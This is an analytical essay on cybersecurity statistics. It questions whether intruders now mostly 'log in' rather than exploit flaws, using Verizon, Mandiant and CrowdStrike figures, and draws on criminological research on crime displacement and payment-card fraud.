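The figures for 2021 are approximate. Verizon's *2022 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2022) named credentials, phishing, exploits and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as the four main ways in, and charted them for 4,250 breaches. SecuritySenses' *Why Hackers Love Credentials* (2023) put credentials at nearly half, phishing at 19% and exploits at 8%. Tenable's *Verizon's 2022 Data Breach Report* (2022) gave 50%, "15+%" and "5+%" for the same breaches. Both rank credentials first, phishing second and exploits third, with credentials ahead by similar margins, which is enough to compare logins with software flaws.

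The 2022 figures come from Verizon's *2023 DBIR Infographic* (2023), which counts only breaches by outsiders. For 2023, Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reported stolen credentials in nearly 38% of breaches. A year later Verizon reduced that figure to 31%. It had counted some complex breaches under both exploitation and credentials, and now assigned each breach to a single route. The exploit and phishing figures did not change.

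The share for stolen credentials fell by 36 points from 2022 to 2025, from 49% to 13%. The two changes of method explain only ten of those points, seven from assigning each breach to one route and three from adding pretexting. The other 26 points come from comparisons on roughly the same basis, in which the share fell from 49% to 38%, from 31% to 22%, and from 22% to 16%.

A fall from 16% to 9% in Mandiant's figures over two years is not enough to establish a trend, but exploits already ranked first in those figures in 2020. In September 2021, when Microsoft popularized the line about hackers logging in, it fitted Verizon's figures, where credentials were several times as common as exploits, but not Mandiant's. Verizon's figures have since moved closer to Mandiant's.

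Exploitation has risen in jumps. According to Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), exploitation as the first step in a breach grew by 180% in a single year, largely because extortion groups used a zero-day in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. Verizon had expected a jump like this a year earlier, after researchers disclosed flaws in Log4j, a component of many other programs, but it came only with the attacks on MOVEit, a much less well-known product.

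Verizon found that VPNs and other edge devices made up 22% of the targets in exploitation cases the following year, up from 3%. In 2025, the flaws Mandiant saw most often were in business applications, namely SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before a fix existed, and six more used it afterward.

Attackers seem to make a habit of finding a flaw in something that many organizations expose to the internet and using it on as many of them as they can. That seems a likelier explanation for this history than bad luck with particular products, because the kind of product was different in each of the three consecutive years. A year with few such attacks would still lower the exploit share considerably, so it may not stay near 31%.

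### How far collection could explain the change

Verizon puts the margin of random error for breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise from 20% to 31%. A more serious possibility is that the dataset began to capture different kinds of breaches.

Verizon's contributors change between editions, and they see different kinds of crime. In the 2025 edition, espionage rose to 17% of breaches, partly because the contributors had changed, and 70% of those espionage breaches began with exploitation. This could have raised the overall share of exploitation considerably. Verizon knew the motive for 8,045 breaches, so 17% is nearly 1,400 espionage cases, of which about 960 would have begun with an exploit. The whole edition had only about 2,000 exploitation cases. Without the espionage cases, exploitation would have been closer to 12% of breaches than 20%.

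That estimate is rough, because Verizon may have calculated the 70% from a smaller set of cases. But it suggests that the rise from 15% to 20% was due in large part to who was sending in data. Espionage is a less convincing explanation for the next rise, to 31%, because state-affiliated groups appeared in only about 15% of the breaches in the 2026 edition.

The 2026 edition has a different problem, because Verizon greatly expanded its bulk collection of data on major public extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs' activity. A year earlier, it had used only a sample of the ransomware data available to it so that ransomware wouldn't overwhelm the rest of the data. Bulk collection could easily overrepresent exploits, because one flaw can produce hundreds of victims whose point of entry is already known. It could also overrepresent deception and stolen tokens, since the Salesforce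 thefts were large public extortion campaigns too.

The number of breaches in the entry figures roughly doubled, from 9,891 to 20,023. That makes it possible to compare counts as well as shares:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the entry figures | 9,891 | 20,023 |
| Began with an exploit | About 2,000 | About 6,200 |
| Began with credential abuse | About 2,200 | About 2,600 |
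| Began with credential abuse, on the old list | About 2,200 | About 3,200 |

The number of credential-abuse breaches rose by around a fifth, while their share fell by nine percentage points. Under the old list of categories, the number rose by nearly half. The falling share is therefore no evidence that fewer organizations are losing data to stolen passwords. The higher number isn't good evidence of an increase either, because Verizon gathered twice as many breaches.

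Exploitation's first-place ranking seems fairly reliable, but the size of its latest jump is much less so. Phishing began about 3,200 breaches, as did credential abuse on the old list, compared with 6,200 for exploitation. For either to overtake exploitation, about 3,000 of the exploitation cases, almost half, would have to be there only because of the new collection methods. That is possible in a year of mass campaigns, but exploitation's share had already tripled in the 2024 edition, before the expansion. Mandiant, which counts only cases it investigated itself, also ranks exploits first.

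### Breaches with no known entry route

By counting only cases with a known first step, Mandiant in effect assumes that the unknown cases resemble them.

Verizon also says it leaves unknowns out of its sample sizes, but this seems to remove few breaches from the entry figures. The edition's main chart of attack methods covers 22,624 breaches. Removing the 8% classed as errors and the 3% classed as misuse leaves about 20,100, close to the 20,023 used for the entry figures. Verizon probably keeps a breach in the sample if it knows anything about the method, for example that the attack ended in ransomware. If so, the third of breaches outside the four named routes may include many for which nobody knows how the intruder got in.

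If all of those breaches had begun with a stolen password, credential abuse would account for 47% and exploitation would still account for 31%. If they had all begun with exploits, exploitation would account for 65%. Neither extreme is plausible, since some of the breaches surely began in other known ways, but the range of possible shares is far wider than the margin of random error.

Logins may be overrepresented among the missing cases. If a company appears on a list of victims of the Oracle campaign, an analyst can infer how the intruder got in without examining the company's machines. A lone intruder with a bought password leaves no such clue. Many ransomware breaches also come to light only because the gang announces them, and the gang may not say how it got in. But edge devices usually can't run EDR, so exploits against them can also go unrecorded.

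Even when investigators find a login, they may not know where the password came from. Verizon describes how phishing can be recorded as credential abuse, because an employee may have given up her password months earlier, through an email that nobody noticed or on an account that her employer doesn't monitor. This affects the separate shares for phishing and credential abuse but not the broader sum that includes both, which counts the case once either way.

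Both datasets also omit failed attempts. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's 2026 edition, points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone detected it, and a good enough record reached a contributor. Attackers might try a thousand stolen passwords for every exploit and still break in more often with exploits. The entry figures would then show exploits ahead, even though almost all attempts were logins.

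## What does CrowdStrike's 82 percent measure?

CrowdStrike's 82% is the share of the malicious activity it detected in 2025 that did not rely on malware. It isn't a share of breaches, because CrowdStrike also detects attacks that fail, and it doesn't show how intruders got in. Verizon, which counts breaches, found malware in 63% of them and ransomware in 48%. Both companies can be right, because they count different things and define malware differently.

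### The series and its dates

In its 2026 edition, CrowdStrike prints a series that rises every year. The last column gives CrowdStrike's earlier descriptions of the same figures.

| Year in the 2026 edition | Malware-free share | CrowdStrike's description nearer the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51% | Attacks in 2019 |
| 2021 | 62% | Detections in the last quarter of 2021 |
| 2022 | 71% | Attacks detected in 2022 |
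| 2023 | 75% | Attacks to gain initial access |
| 2024 | 79% | Detections in 2024 |
| 2025 | 82% | Detections in 2025 |

The first row probably has the wrong year. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) gave 51% for 2019 and 40% for 2018, as did its press release. CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) gave the same percentages for 2020 and 2019. CrowdStrike may have revised its old data, but a labeling error seems more likely because both numbers moved by exactly one year. ITPro's *Malware-free attacks surged in 2024 as attackers drop malicious software* reported that the 2025 edition also gave 40% for 2019.

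The threat overview in CrowdStrike's *2021 Global Threat Report* (2021), the edition in between, gives no malware-free share, so it doesn't show which dates are right. It counts "interactive intrusions", in which a person types commands on the victim's machines, and reports that they quadrupled in two years. If the original dates are right, the malware-free share still rose from 51% to 82%, but over six years instead of five, and the series has no real figure for 2020.

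The 62% figure has a different weakness because CrowdStrike's *2022 Global Threat Report* (2022) took it from a single quarter. Earlier in 2021, when announcing a threat hunting report, CrowdStrike had put the share at 68% over three months. The two figures differ by six points, more than any of the last three annual rises. If CrowdStrike had used 68% for 2021, the next year's increase would have been three points instead of nine.

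The malware-free share can rise because malware-free detections increase, because malware detections fall, or both. Suppose that CrowdStrike had 100 detections at the start, 51 of them malware-free. The share would reach 82% if malware-free detections more than quadrupled and malware detections stayed at 49. It would also reach 82% if malware-free detections stayed at 51 and malware detections fell to 11. CrowdStrike publishes the series as percentages, which can't distinguish between these possibilities. ITPro confused the share with the number of attacks when it wrote in a subheading that malware-free attacks "have increased by 40% since 2019". The share had risen by 39 percentage points, nearly doubling, but the number of attacks could have changed by any amount.

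### What counts as malware-free

The 2020 edition has the most exact definition. An attack was malware-free if its "initial tactic" wrote no file or file fragment to disk. An attack used malware if it wrote a malicious file to disk and CrowdStrike's software detected the attempt to run it, whether or not the software blocked it.

CrowdStrike's two examples of malware-free attacks were remote logins with stolen credentials and code that runs from memory. Most people would call malicious code malware even when it runs from memory. Verizon would too, because it defines malware as any malicious software, script or code that runs on a device and alters it without the owner's informed consent, with no requirement that the code be saved to disk.

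The 2022 edition changed the wording to attackers pursuing their objectives "without writing malware to the endpoint", an endpoint being a laptop, server or similar machine. That fits remote management tools better, since installing one writes files to disk that aren't malicious. But the foreword to the same edition describes the 62% as attacks that consist of hands-on-keyboard activity, which is different because a person at a keyboard can use malware and an automated attack can avoid it.

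An infographic in CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report* called the 75% a share of "attacks to gain initial access". That wording would make it a measure of how attackers first get in, but it is hard to take literally because CrowdStrike puts the 75% in a series where the figures before and after it are shares of detections. The 2026 edition's threat overview returns to "detections" and doesn't define "malware-free".

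Even if the percentage measured how intruders got in, it would not separate logins from the use of software flaws. An exploit that runs code in memory meets the 2020 definition, and so may an exploit followed only by commands built into Windows. CrowdStrike seems to have counted some exploits this way. SoS-VO's *Threat Actors Getting Smarter as China-Linked Attacks Rise* reported that CrowdStrike gave two reasons for the increase to 71% in 2022: the abuse of valid credentials and the pace at which new software flaws appeared and attackers exploited them. Break-ins through software flaws can therefore raise the percentage, even though people cite it as proof that intruders log in.

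Another CrowdStrike figure, the share of cloud incidents that involved abuse of valid accounts, comes closer to the slogan. It was 35% in the 2026 edition. According to ITPro, the 2025 edition also gave 35%, for the first half of 2024, and called valid accounts the main way into cloud systems. So this share stayed the same while the malware-free share rose from 79% to 82%. The number of incidents involving valid accounts may still have grown, since CrowdStrike saw 37% more intrusions by attackers who deliberately targeted cloud services.

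### What CrowdStrike can detect

CrowdStrike now monitors more than it did when the series began, and many of the additions could only produce malware-free detections. In 2020 it described a system that tracked the behavior of every program on its customers' machines. It promoted new protection for accounts and cloud services in the forewords to the 2021 and 2022 editions. By the 2026 edition, it was collecting data from endpoints, cloud systems, accounts and networks, and its OverWatch analysts had also begun to search records from other companies' security products.

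A suspicious login to a cloud service writes no file to the customer's disk. If CrowdStrike starts to detect such logins and includes them in the total, the malware-free share rises even if intruders behave as they did before. For example, if 75 of 100 endpoint detections are malware-free, adding 39 detections of suspicious logins raises the share from 75% to 82%.

Whether this happened depends on which products' detections count toward the percentage, and CrowdStrike's wording is unclear on that. The 2022 edition's phrase, "detections indexed by the CrowdStrike Security Cloud", could include detections from every product. But new products are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the rise from 40% to 51% appeared in the 2020 edition, before CrowdStrike announced the new account protection.

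The mix of customers also affects the figure. In 2018 the malware-free share was between 25% and 45% in every region. In 2019 it jumped in North America and fell about as far in Latin America. If a company gained customers faster in one region than another, its global figure would change even if the share in each region stayed the same.

CrowdStrike also misses malware on machines that don't run its software, and some ransomware crews now seek out such machines. In 2025, Scattered Spider, the group that telephones help desks, deployed ransomware only on VMware ESXi, software that lets one physical server run many virtual ones. In one intrusion, the group copied the database of the company's scrambled account passwords three hours after calling the help desk. In that time it touched only one machine with EDR, and it copied the database on a virtual machine that had none.

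Such an attack may produce several malware-free detections and no malware detection, and still end with encrypted servers.

### One intrusion under each company's rules

A single intrusion often produces both malware and malware-free detections. CrowdStrike's 2022 edition describes a ransomware crew, WIZARD SPIDER, that used a valid account to reach a server through Windows' remote desktop feature. The crew then injected malware into a legitimate Microsoft program and, on a second server, harvested credentials with a tool that comes with Windows. The login and the Windows tool fit the malware-free label, but the injected code presumably doesn't, unless it ran only from memory.

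A hypothetical case shows how the published figures fit together. An infostealer on an employee's home computer copies her VPN password. A criminal buys the login, enters her employer's network, installs a remote management tool, copies data and deploys ransomware. The employer runs CrowdStrike's software on its servers and sends CrowdStrike its login records.

| Event | CrowdStrike's detections | Verizon's record |
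|---|---|---|
| Infostealer on the home computer | None | Probably nothing, unless someone traces the password |
| Login to the VPN | 1 malware-free | Stolen credentials, as the first step |
| Built-in commands to list accounts and copy passwords | 4 malware-free | Hacking |
| Remote management tool on three servers | 3 malware-free | Remote management software, which Verizon charts among types of malware |
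| Upload of company files | 1 malware-free | Disclosure of data, which makes this a breach |
| Ransomware on two servers | 2 malware | Malware and ransomware |
| **Total** | **9 of 11 malware-free (82%)** | **One breach, with malware** |

If the company hired Mandiant, Mandiant would record one ransomware investigation that began with stolen credentials. The number of alerts is arbitrary, and another product might raise three or thirty. But the pattern is realistic, because an intruder must take many small steps before the ransomware runs, and each can set off an alert. If every breach looked like this one, CrowdStrike could report that 82% of detections were malware-free, and Verizon could report that 100% of breaches involved malware.

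Now suppose the criminal gets in by exploiting a flaw in the VPN gateway and does everything else the same way. The gateway can't run EDR and there is no login to flag, so CrowdStrike records eight malware-free detections out of ten, or 80%. Verizon records the first step as an exploit instead of stolen credentials. The malware-free share falls by just two points, even though the intruder has broken in rather than logged in.

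If CrowdStrike's software blocks the upload and the ransomware, nobody loses any data, so the case counts among CrowdStrike's detections but not among Verizon's breaches. This probably explains much of the difference between the companies' figures. CrowdStrike wrote that its OverWatch team helped stop more than 35,000 attempted breaches in 2019, and an intruder it stops early may never deploy ransomware.

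### Malware in Verizon's breaches

Verizon doesn't report a malware-free share, but its data allows an estimate. Verizon found malware in 63% of breaches and classed 11% as employee error or misuse, which rarely involve malware. If we exclude that 11%, malware appears in about 71% of the remaining breaches, so around 29% were malware-free, far below CrowdStrike's 82%.

The 29% estimate could be too high, because Verizon records only what its contributors know, and an investigator may miss malware that the intruder has deleted. It could also be too low, because Verizon charts remote management software with malware, so its 63% may include some breaches that CrowdStrike would call malware-free.

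The two companies also report opposite trends. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches involving hacking and the share involving malware have both risen over the past few years, and Verizon attributes much of the increase to ransomware. Its recent bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs may exaggerate the increase. Still, CrowdStrike's own 2026 edition gives little reason to think malware is disappearing. Ransomware crews named record numbers of victims in the second half of 2025, and incidents with fake CAPTCHA pages, which trick visitors into installing malware, rose by 563% over the year.

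### Evidence that intruders changed tools

Intruders do seem to have changed some of their tools, and Verizon's evidence on this point is better than CrowdStrike's because it comes from breaches. In the elaborate break-ins that Verizon calls system intrusion, which make up about 60% of its breaches, the use of remote management tools grew by 240% in a year, while the use of backdoors (hidden ways back into a machine) and command-and-control software (which lets an intruder send the machine orders from outside) fell by 27%.

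The two changes are consistent with each other, because a remote management tool does much the same job. It gives the intruder a session on the victim's computer, and the tool's maker often supplies the servers that the intruder would otherwise have to set up.

Verizon makes a similar point about Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit for testing companies' defenses that criminals have long used to control victims' machines. Verizon writes that attackers seem to be relying on it less as defenders get better at detecting and blocking it. This is Verizon's interpretation, not a measurement.

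Verizon also describes a common attack that needs no malicious code to gain control of a computer. The attacker signs an employee up for so many mailing lists that spam floods her inbox. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts her on Microsoft Teams and offers to fix the problem if she shares her screen and lets them control her computer. The screen-sharing software is often part of the operating system, and her employer has usually approved it.

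These figures support only limited conclusions. Growth of 240% could take a tool from 1% of breaches to 3.4%, or from 10% to 34%. Across all of Verizon's breaches, backdoors and command-and-control software rose slightly, from 14% to 16%. This malware may have become more common outside system intrusion, or the two calculations may use different sets of cases. Verizon also reports more attacks through desktop-sharing software, but it attributes part of that growth to intruders exploiting flaws in such services, which counts as breaking in.

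The change is also limited to how intruders control machines. Ransomware appeared in 77% of system intrusion breaches. Many intruders seem to have replaced the malware they used to stay connected while still using ransomware to extort money.

### Malware as a source of logins

Infostealers make the malware-free label still harder to interpret, because malware on one device, perhaps a personal one, can steal the login used for a malware-free intrusion elsewhere. Verizon found in its previous edition that employees fairly often had work credentials on their personal devices. Verizon also describes spies who pose as recruiters and ask targets to download and fix a software project that contains malware, which someone looking for a new job has good reason to do at home.

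One infection can also lead to many logins, so more malware can produce a higher malware-free share. In November 2025, attackers tampered with 690 packages on npm, a public library of reusable code, to spread an infostealer called ShaiHulud. CrowdStrike left some of its own credentials in a public code repository as bait to see what criminals do with credentials stolen this way. In one case, somebody used them to explore the cloud account and then tried to run one of Anthropic's Claude models in seven regions of the cloud provider's network. An intruder who did that with a real victim's credentials would need no malware, although the credentials might have come from thousands of infected machines.

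Verizon's evidence linking credential leaks to ransomware is suggestive but easy to overstate. Of the ransomware victims Verizon examined, 73% had a known leak that year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before their names became public. That is only about 37% of all the victims examined. Verizon's chart of the timing has a sample of 4,395.

The leaks include credentials stolen by means other than infostealers. The 95 days are also counted back from the day the gang named the victim, not from the break-in. The gang may have spent weeks inside the network and more weeks negotiating before that day, so some of the leaks could have happened after the break-in.

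Leaks are also so common that chance could explain much of the pattern. If a small organization's typical seven leaks a year occurred at random times, any given 95-day period would have about an 88% chance of including at least one. Real leaks probably come in batches, which would lower that number. A better test would compare the victims with similar organizations that no gang attacked, but Verizon doesn't report that comparison. Brokers do sell logins stolen by infostealers, and ransomware gangs buy them, but the 95-day figure doesn't show how much ransomware starts that way.

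### The seller's interest

CrowdStrike profits when customers worry about attacks that ordinary antivirus software misses. In its press release for the 2020 edition, it cited the malware-free figure as evidence of the need to go beyond traditional antivirus. In the 2021 release, it said that protecting identities was central to any company's defense and urged readers to adopt cloud-based security technology of the kind it sells. Its website now advertises a 2026 ranking that names it a leader in detecting threats to identities. CrowdStrike has kept using the malware-free figure as its product range and the purchases it recommends have grown.

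Centrify, SGNL and Microsoft, which spread the slogan about logging in, were also promoting identity products at the time. Verizon, a telecommunications company, has its own interests, and its 2026 report suggests that owners of outdated cellular routers consider private mobile networks.

None of this refutes the data. Security companies have an interest in exaggerating, but they also have attack records that hardly anyone else can collect. CrowdStrike has had much the same incentive throughout the series, so the incentive alone can't explain why the share rose. Verizon's contributors, who include police forces and insurance brokers, supplied the evidence that intruders are using more remote management tools.

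Commercial interest is more likely to affect which numbers a company features and how it describes them. On the web page for its 2026 report, CrowdStrike lists the 82% and then writes that adversaries are no longer "breaking in" but logging in. In the same sentence, it says they are "weaponizing zero-day vulnerabilities", and the list above includes a 42% increase in zero-days that attackers exploited before public disclosure. Exploiting a zero-day is a form of breaking in, so CrowdStrike's own evidence contradicts its slogan, which is a reason to trust its data more than its summary of them.

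## What is displacement, and how would one recognize it?

Displacement happens when a prevention measure makes offenders' usual crime harder and they respond by changing the time, place, target, method or type of crime. When security companies say that intruders log in because software defenses have improved, they are claiming displacement from one method to another. Criminologists have looked for displacement in more than a hundred evaluations of measures such as locks, gates and cameras, and have usually not found it. But payment card fraud is a closer parallel to computer intrusion, and much of it does seem to have moved.

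### What criminologists have found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make a particular crime harder or less rewarding instead of reforming the offender. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In another 27%, crime also fell in places, at times or against targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One reason is that offenders don't know exactly how far a measure extends, so they stay away from more than they need to.

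Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, breaks the results down by type. (The rows add up to 572 checks, two fewer than the published total.)

| What offenders change | Example | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A drug market moves a few streets away from a patrol | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | Burglars turn to robbery | 140 | 26% | 16% |
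| Target | Burglars switch from homes to businesses | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Burglars come in at the front after gates close the back alley | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol goes off duty | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The claim that intruders log in because software defenses have hardened describes a change of method. There is little evidence on this kind of displacement. Researchers checked for it only 49 times and found it 11 times.

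Displacement can also be partial. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented, the amount that moved was smaller on average. If a measure prevents 100 burglaries and 50 more occur nearby, there are still 50 fewer overall. The new crimes may also be more or less serious than the ones prevented.

These percentages are only a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish whether either had occurred. Guerette adds that offenders may move to places researchers have no data on, or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The true rate of displacement may therefore be higher than 26%.

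Later reviews mostly agree that displacement is not inevitable. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of measures in medium-sized and large areas and found displacement uncommon there too. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research center CREST, reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement much more often, in 38 of 69 studies (55%).

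Part of the difference probably comes from how each counted displacement. CREST counts a whole study as positive if any form of displacement appeared. Guerette and Bowers made more than five checks per evaluation, and a study could be positive on one and negative on the rest. CREST also included police patrols, which accounted for many of its cases of crime moving to another place, whereas Guerette and Bowers excluded studies of targeted police tactics.

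CREST found diffusion of benefits in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is hard to rely on, because fewer than half as many studies measured diffusion as measured displacement, and researchers may be more likely to measure diffusion where they already suspect it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Bogotá. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) report that the direct effects were modest and that crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. Homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city, but the evidence is only suggestive. They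 interpret this to mean that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion.

That fits the three conditions that Guerette thinks matter most: how motivated the offender is, how familiar he is with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby. When a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one, but a career criminal who needs the money may look for other targets or learn a new skill. Guerette cautions that researchers have barely tested these ideas, but on all three conditions intruders look more likely to switch than the average offender in the reviews. Ransomware gangs and spies have lasting motives, they can try another method or another company without traveling, and a gang that lacks a skill can buy access from a broker.

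One of CREST's cases closely resembles the supposed change from breaking in to logging in. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its physical security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing security checks for the traffickers or supplying information and access cards. CREST classes this as a change of perpetrator, but for the traffickers it was arguably a change of method, from getting past the port's security to using someone who already had access.

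### Chip cards and online fraud

A criminal who steals the data on a card's magnetic stripe can copy it onto a blank card and use that in a shop. A chip is much harder to copy. But chips do little to protect online purchases, where the buyer usually types in the card number. When American banks and shops adopted chip cards, online fraud was therefore an obvious alternative for criminals, many of whom already had the stolen data they needed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* suggests predicting displacement by asking which change would be easiest for the offender.

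For the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) surveyed the card networks about the year when chip payments began to grow rapidly. A Federal Reserve presentation (2018) gives the 2015 rate for remote fraud, which is mostly online.

| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% | +23 points |
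| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent in person | $12.17 | $9.34 | −23% |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent remotely | $15.45 | $18.71 | +21% |
| All card fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 | −1% |

Counterfeit cards were the largest type of card fraud in 2015. In 2016 they ranked second, at $2.62 billion, behind the fraudulent use of account numbers, at $3.46 billion.

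Online shopping was also growing, which gave criminals more to steal. Dividing the amount of remote fraud by the remote fraud rate gives remote spending, which by this calculation grew by about 11%. Remote fraud grew by 34%, so the growth of online shopping explains only about a third of the increase.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much fraud moved. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.88 billion higher, and remote fraud about $0.80 billion lower. The amounts are close enough to suggest that most of the fraud chips prevented in shops moved online.

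But that estimate assumes that the rates would have stayed level without chips, and they might not have. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud on cards and ATM withdrawals rose from $7.99 to $10.80 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, before chips were common. Some of the later rise in remote fraud might have happened anyway, and an overall fraud rate that stopped rising in 2016 may have been an improvement on the earlier trend. The trade publication Digital Transactions also attributed the growth of remote fraud to data breaches, which put stolen card numbers into criminals' hands.

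Britain went through a similar change several years earlier, when its banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, report that fraud in shops declined while fraud at foreign ATMs and fraud without the physical card rose steeply. Criminals went on cloning British cards and withdrew cash in countries whose machines did not yet check the chip. The banks had correctly predicted that they would lose less to lost and stolen cards within the UK, but they had not foreseen how quickly criminals would change tactics, and their losses from remote fraud rose far above the forecast.

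Many British banks then began adding checks to online payments too. According to the consumer organization Which?, one-time passcodes and similar checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and cases of remote card fraud rose 13% in 2025 to a record 3.2 million. Computer Weekly reported that losses from remote purchases with stolen card details rose only 3%, to £423.5 million. If the two figures cover the same fraud, the average loss per case fell about 9%.

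Computer Weekly also reported a 19% rise in a different crime, tricking people into making payments themselves. It is unclear whether card security contributed to that increase. The American figures could not have shown a shift to this crime, because they exclude payments that the account holder authorized. They also exclude fraudulent payments that the card system refused, so they show only where criminals succeeded.

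### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore use payment cards to illustrate a general model of attack and defense. An attacker could reach a defender's valuable asset by several routes, and the defender can pay to close any of them. The defender knows what each defense costs but can only guess what each route would cost the attacker.

In each round, the attacker takes the cheapest open route if the prize is worth more than the attack costs. The defender learns from the attack which route was weakest and can close it. The attacker then takes the cheapest route that remains. This continues until every open route costs more than the prize is worth, or until the defender decides that another defense isn't worth buying.

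Suppose that a company's data is worth 8 to an intruder, who can exploit a software flaw at a cost of 3, deceive the help desk at a cost of 6, or bribe an administrator at a cost of 10. (The numbers and their order are invented.) The intruder exploits the flaw and gains 5. The company fixes the flaw, so the intruder deceives the help desk instead and gains 2. The company then tightens the help desk's procedures. Bribery is still possible, but it would cost more than the data is worth, so the intruder gives up.

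Fixing the flaw reduced the intruder's gain from 5 to 2, though it did not stop the intruder. Without that fix, the help desk's new procedures would have achieved nothing. The company never had to do anything about bribery.

The amount of displacement depends on how much the data is worth to the intruder. The table shows what the intruder gains in each round if that value is 5, 8 or 12.

| Routes closed | Cheapest route left | Data worth 5 | Data worth 8 | Data worth 12 |
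|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Software flaw (3) | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Flaw | Help desk (6) | Gives up | 2 | 6 |
| Flaw and help desk | Bribery (10) | Gives up | Gives up | 2 |

The intruder who wants the most valuable data changes method twice, while the one who wants the least valuable data never does. A company with very valuable data should therefore expect more displacement than an ordinary one, and needs to block more methods before attackers give up.

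This also helps to reconcile the model with the criminological reviews. Imagine 100 companies, each facing one intruder. Fifty have data worth 5, 30 have data worth 8 and 20 have data worth 12. If all of them fix the flaw, half of the intruders stop and the other half switch to the help desk, so the number of attacks falls from 100 to 50. An observer who saw only the 50 successful intrusions might conclude that fixing flaws was useless.

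Hardening doesn't always change an intruder's method. If the company raised the cost of exploiting the flaw from 3 to 5, the intruder would pay more and keep exploiting it. The intruder would switch to deceiving the help desk only if the cost of exploiting the flaw rose above 6, which is what deceiving the help desk costs. An intruder may also change methods when nobody has hardened anything. If new tools cut the cost of deceiving the help desk from 6 to 2, the intruder would switch even though the flaw was as easy to exploit as before. That would look like displacement in a chart of attack methods, but the new tools would have caused it, not hardening.

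Böhme and Moore's example has 25 routes of attack. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, each further route costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knew all of this would close 11 routes at the start and suffer no attacks. With moderate uncertainty about the attacker's costs, a defender who can add defenses later does best by closing nine routes at the start, and then suffers an attack in 6.1% of rounds. A defender who has to choose all defenses in advance would close 12 and suffer attacks in 2.4% of rounds, but would get a lower return on security spending (31.2% against 52.8%). It can therefore be rational for a defender who can afford the losses to leave some routes open and wait to see which ones attackers use. A defender who does this can expect some displacement.

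Attackers probably switch routes faster and more completely in the model than in reality. The modeled attacker knows exactly how much effort every route takes and switches at once, whereas real offenders have to find new targets and learn new methods. In the worked example, the software flaw also stays closed for good. In practice, somebody may find another flaw the following month, which would reopen the easier route.

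### Four tests

A rise in one kind of attack after defenses against another improve does not by itself establish displacement. The model and the card figures suggest four tests.

The change in attackers' methods should come after defenses harden. In the worked example, the intruder has no reason to call the help desk until the company has fixed the flaw. If attackers were already switching before defenses improved, something else must have started the switch. A delay is less of a problem for the theory, because attackers need time to adapt and displacement may emerge gradually. The American card figures are consistent with this order but can't confirm it, because remote fraud and chip payments jumped in the same year and annual totals don't show which rose first.

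The change should also be larger where the hardening was greater. Guerette recommends measuring before and after in three groups: the one that received the protection, the one to which crime might move, and a similar group that the measure could not have affected. For intrusions, a researcher could compare companies that greatly improved their software defenses with similar companies that did not. If attackers changed method, their logins should have risen more at the companies that improved. But some attackers may have changed target instead, and kept using exploits against the companies that didn't improve. Those companies would then be a poor control group, because the hardening elsewhere had affected them too. The withdrawals from foreign ATMs are good evidence of displacement by this test, because the cloned cards were used where the protection was missing.

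Displacement also requires the substitute method to rise in absolute numbers, not just as a share of the total. Like CrowdStrike's malware-free share, the share of logins can rise simply because exploits become rarer, without any attacker changing method. Remote card fraud easily meets this requirement, because it grew by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell. The requirement is harder to check for intrusions, because many published figures are percentages and the counts depend on how many cases the publisher collected.

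Finally, no rival cause should explain the timing. The substitute may have become easier or more profitable, as online fraud did when more people shopped online. New offenders may have arrived who never used the old method, or record-keepers may have changed their categories. For payment cards, we can estimate roughly how much the growth in online shopping explains, since online spending grew by 11% and remote fraud by 34%. The effect of data breaches is harder to measure, but they would probably have increased counterfeiting too, since criminals can use stolen card data for both kinds of fraud. Counterfeiting fell, so breaches alone can't explain the shift. For intrusions, an obvious rival cause is companies' move to cloud services, where exploits are rare.

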